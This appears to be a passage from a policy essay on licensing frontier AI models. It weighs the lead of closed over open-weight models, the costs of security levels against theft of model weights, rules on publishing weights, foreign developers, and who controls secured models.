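Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, draws the opposite conclusion from the short gap. If open-weight models soon have the same abilities, restricting the best closed models seems pointless, and governments should focus on preparing for attacks. The argument is convincing for a model that is about to lose its lead but weaker for a new one, partly because the gap in a dangerous ability can be longer than the average gap.

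The size of the gap between models depends on how it is measured, as hacking tests show. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, on Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known software flaws. Epoch AI's combined measure, however, put it half a year behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short hacking tasks and by nearly seven on long simulated attacks, though the institute considers the second result weaker evidence because it ran fewer such simulations. Developers can also tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with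 private ones.

Unreleased models are further ahead than these figures suggest. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the two companies' unreleased models are far more powerful than their public ones. An unreleased version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Interconnects newsletter article *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Longer testing in the United States therefore makes the gap between public models look smaller while increasing what a thief could gain.

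The evidence on where the gap between open-weight and closed models is heading is mixed. In hacking, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in mid-2026. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could widen the gap by training on feedback from their users. Patel's *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) predicts that three months will represent a larger difference in ability as progress speeds up. Both are forecasts, and a licensing agency would do better to measure the gap every few months than to rely on either.

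The calculation above also covers only one theft. An intruder who stays in the network can copy each new model as the developer finishes it, renewing the lead each time. This is the best reason to secure the developer's systems even if each model is soon out of date.

A short lead makes some protection less burdensome. In the earlier example, a limit of 2.9 megabytes an hour on outgoing data meant that stealing a model with one trillion weights would take five years. If the model will lose its lead within nine months, a theft that takes a year is slow enough. The limit could then rise fivefold, to about 14 megabytes an hour, and researchers could get more of their work out of the enclave. The agency could also end the duty to protect a model once an open-weight model matched it in every dangerous ability, though the developer's unpublished methods might still need protection.

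### What protection costs

The financial cost is the easiest to estimate, although most published figures cover single measures or whole companies rather than RAND's security levels. In 2021, Microsoft promised to spend $20 billion on cybersecurity over five years, including on products it sells. The 2023 break-in with a stolen Microsoft key still happened, so even $4 billion a year does not guarantee protection from a state.

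Vetting is cheap by comparison. The US government has charged its agencies roughly $5,000 to $6,000 for a Top Secret background investigation in recent years, so investigating 500 employees would cost about $3 million. Waiting months for the results would probably cost a developer more.

Staff are a larger expense. The next table is based on an assumed cost of $400,000 a year per security employee. The staff numbers are also assumptions, meant only to show the scale. For comparison, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at typical efficiency, which costs $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

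| Level | Assumed security staff | Cost per year | Share of a $140 million run | Main costs left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 10 | $4 million | 3% | Software and outside reviews |
| SL3 | 50 | $20 million | 14% | Rewriting research tools |
| SL4 | 300 | $120 million | 86% | New chips, separate machines |
| SL5 | 1,000 | $400 million | 286% | Shielded buildings, an isolated network, slower research |

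At the higher security levels, the costs left out could exceed the salaries. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for shielded racks around the machines that process weights, and for two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites. These measures have to be in the plans before construction starts.

Any loss of computing speed would be expensive too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, so a security measure that wasted 1 percent of it would cost $8 billion. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues found that confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 chips slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7 percent and hardly slowed the largest models. The tests did not cover training across thousands of chips, where encrypting the traffic between them could cause a larger slowdown.

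Whether a security level is worth its cost depends on how long a stolen model would stay ahead. Suppose a stolen model does $500 million of harm to outsiders for each month of that lead, and the SL4 staff in the table cut the yearly chance of theft by ten percentage points. On average, they would prevent $100 million of harm if the lead were two months, which is less than their $120 million cost, and $450 million if it were nine months.

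Slower research is harder to value in money. If isolation slows a developer's research by 10 percent, the developer loses 1.2 months of progress a year. Other licensees would lose the same, but foreign rivals would not. If a theft would give a foreign rival six months of progress, isolation breaks even when it lowers the yearly chance of theft by 20 percentage points, since 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. People who want AI development to slow down would count the lost time as a benefit.

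Security can also delay models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pre-training, the main phase of training, for a recent model to allow for more security. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a training delay in November. A delay before training is probably the least harmful kind, because customers do not yet depend on the model and there are no weights to steal.

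A rule does more damage when developers cannot carry it out. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that Anthropic responded to the June 2026 export requirement by switching off its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for every customer in the world, because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. A license should therefore give developers time to build the controls it requires, except in an emergency.

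### Small firms, universities and outside researchers

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, according to Mowshowitz. The assumed payroll for SL5 would use 0.3 percent of that each year. A smaller company that spent $140 million a year on one large training run could probably afford SL3, but SL4 would almost double its costs. Probably only a few of the largest companies could afford SL5.

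Small firms could share some of the cost. A cloud company could build an approved site and rent sealed sections of it to ten developers, each with its own machines and keys. If the developers split the SL4 payroll evenly, each would pay $12 million. But the shared site would attract more thieves, and a dishonest employee of the cloud company might be able to reach several developers' models.

Few universities can afford a $140 million training run, so at first the condition would exclude almost none of them. At the threefold yearly improvement assumed earlier, the same model would cost about $1.7 million to train after four years. If the agency hadn't raised its capability threshold by then, university laboratories would need frontier security, probably for models no better than free ones. The threshold should rise as free models improve, unless the abilities it covers are so dangerous that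 every extra copy matters.

The bigger loss for universities would be access to other people's models. AISI points out that some safety research, including some of its own, requires the weights. If developers kept their weights secret, outside researchers would have to study weaker models, and some dangerous behavior might appear only in stronger ones. A license could require developers to reserve places in their research enclaves for outsiders. The agency would choose these researchers so that developers could not exclude their critics. Visitors would face the same vetting and output limits as employees, and these restrictions would suit planned experiments better than open-ended exploration.

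### Publishing weights under a license

A duty to keep weights secret is meant to prevent theft, but it also forbids the owner to publish them. On December 1, Amazon released the weights of Ergo, the most capable American open-weight model on Raschka's list. If Ergo had been a covered model under a strict secrecy condition, Amazon would have broken the law by releasing them.

The case for letting developers publish model weights is strong. According to AISI, users can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it, and rely on it not to change or disappear. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that many countries have no other practical route to advanced AI of their own. It cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs.

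*The Open-Weight Paradox* also argues that restrictions push users toward unsupervised channels. As evidence, it cites a survey in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey is weak support, since an employee who pastes a document into a banned chatbot is not looking for a model without safeguards. The paper's better example is a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months.

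On the other side, nobody can recall published weights. A legislature has three main ways to deal with this.

Hess reported that the US government's voluntary review of frontier models exempts American open-weight models. Supporters can argue that checks on American releases would leave open-weight development to China, whose best open-weight model is already about three months ahead of Ergo. But a review before release is the only chance to stop a dangerous open-weight model, so an exemption removes the check where a mistake is hardest to correct. It could also weaken security generally if developers could avoid their security duties by saying they planned to publish the weights. A leak before the planned date might expose a version without safety training, so an exempt developer should at least have to guard the weights until release.

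**A ban above a threshold** is easy to understand and enforce, and it matches the reasoning behind the secrecy duty. But it also forbids releases that would add nothing to the danger. Kimi K3.1 Pro was free to download four weeks before Ergo and scored higher, so banning Ergo would have denied criminals very little. To avoid this, the threshold would have to rise with the best free model, which would make the ban much like a review.

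**Review before release.** The agency asks what publication would add to what people can already download. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 61 on the 100-point test in the earlier example. The older model, at 48, could be released immediately. The mid-sized student model, at 63, might pass if its extra points did not come from a dangerous skill. Model X, at 72, would have to wait. The scores should come from tests run without safeguards.

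A review that compares each new model with the best open-weight model can let dangerous abilities through in small steps. If the agency approves a model that scores two points higher, the next applicant can use that model as the baseline and ask for two points more. After five such approvals, the public has a model that the agency would have refused at the start. The agency therefore also needs a fixed limit for the most dangerous abilities, regardless of which models are already openly available.

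Review fits a license best, because it allows the release of harmless models and puts the burden of proof on the developer. The regulator could also approve a release in stages. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners before offering wider access, and planned to publish the weights later. This gave defenders some time to look for flaws, although Interconnects doubts that such precautions matter much once the weights are public.

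### Developers abroad

A US license would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai when they train and publish models in China. It could cover a foreign company that sells access to a closed model in the United States, but the agency would need the company's permission, and probably its government's, to inspect data centers abroad. American companies also run Chinese open-weight models for paying customers. Congress could forbid that for a particularly dangerous model, though users could still download the weights and run them elsewhere.

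Foreign open-weight releases weaken the case for restricting American open-weight models more than they weaken the case for preventing theft. Protecting an American developer's unreleased models from theft is useful as long as they are better than the models that foreign developers such as Moonshot publish. That benefit disappears only if foreign developers catch up by themselves.

Developers might move abroad to avoid the condition, or withhold new products from countries that impose it. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 releases, notes that large developers have sometimes released models there late or not at all. A license could discourage relocation by applying to the company and its copies of the weights wherever they are, so that an American developer's data center in another country had to meet the same standard. Agreements with allies could spare companies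 from having several governments inspect the same site, but each government would have to trust the others' inspectors.

### Who controls the secured models

If security works, the most capable models stay with a few companies and the governments that supervise them. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to stop releasing their best models and use them only internally. Patel fears that this will happen anyway, because releasing a model takes work that slows the race to build the next one. He proposes barring companies from using a model to develop its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days.

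Patel's rule is compatible with secret weights, because customers can use a model without having a copy. It conflicts with the strictest security, because a public service sends out far more data than an isolated enclave is allowed to. A developer at SL5 could serve a few customers within that limit, or release a weaker model, but it could not offer its best model to millions of people. Congress would have to decide whether it feared theft or secret use more, and its answer might be different for a model that writes software than for one that can design weapons.

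Weak security would not spread power widely. A spy who steals weights gives them to one government, which has strong reason to keep them secret. Publishing frontier weights would help more people, but mostly those with large data centers. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, according to figures in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Smaller models that run on ordinary computers do more for everyone else, and the license condition need not cover them.

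A license that protects the power a developer gets from its models can also limit that power, by requiring the developer to tell the agency what its internal models can do and who uses them. The developer's board and outside testers should have the same information, so that the agency is not the only one that knows about the strongest models. The statute should also bar the agency from using the security condition to demand unrelated favors.
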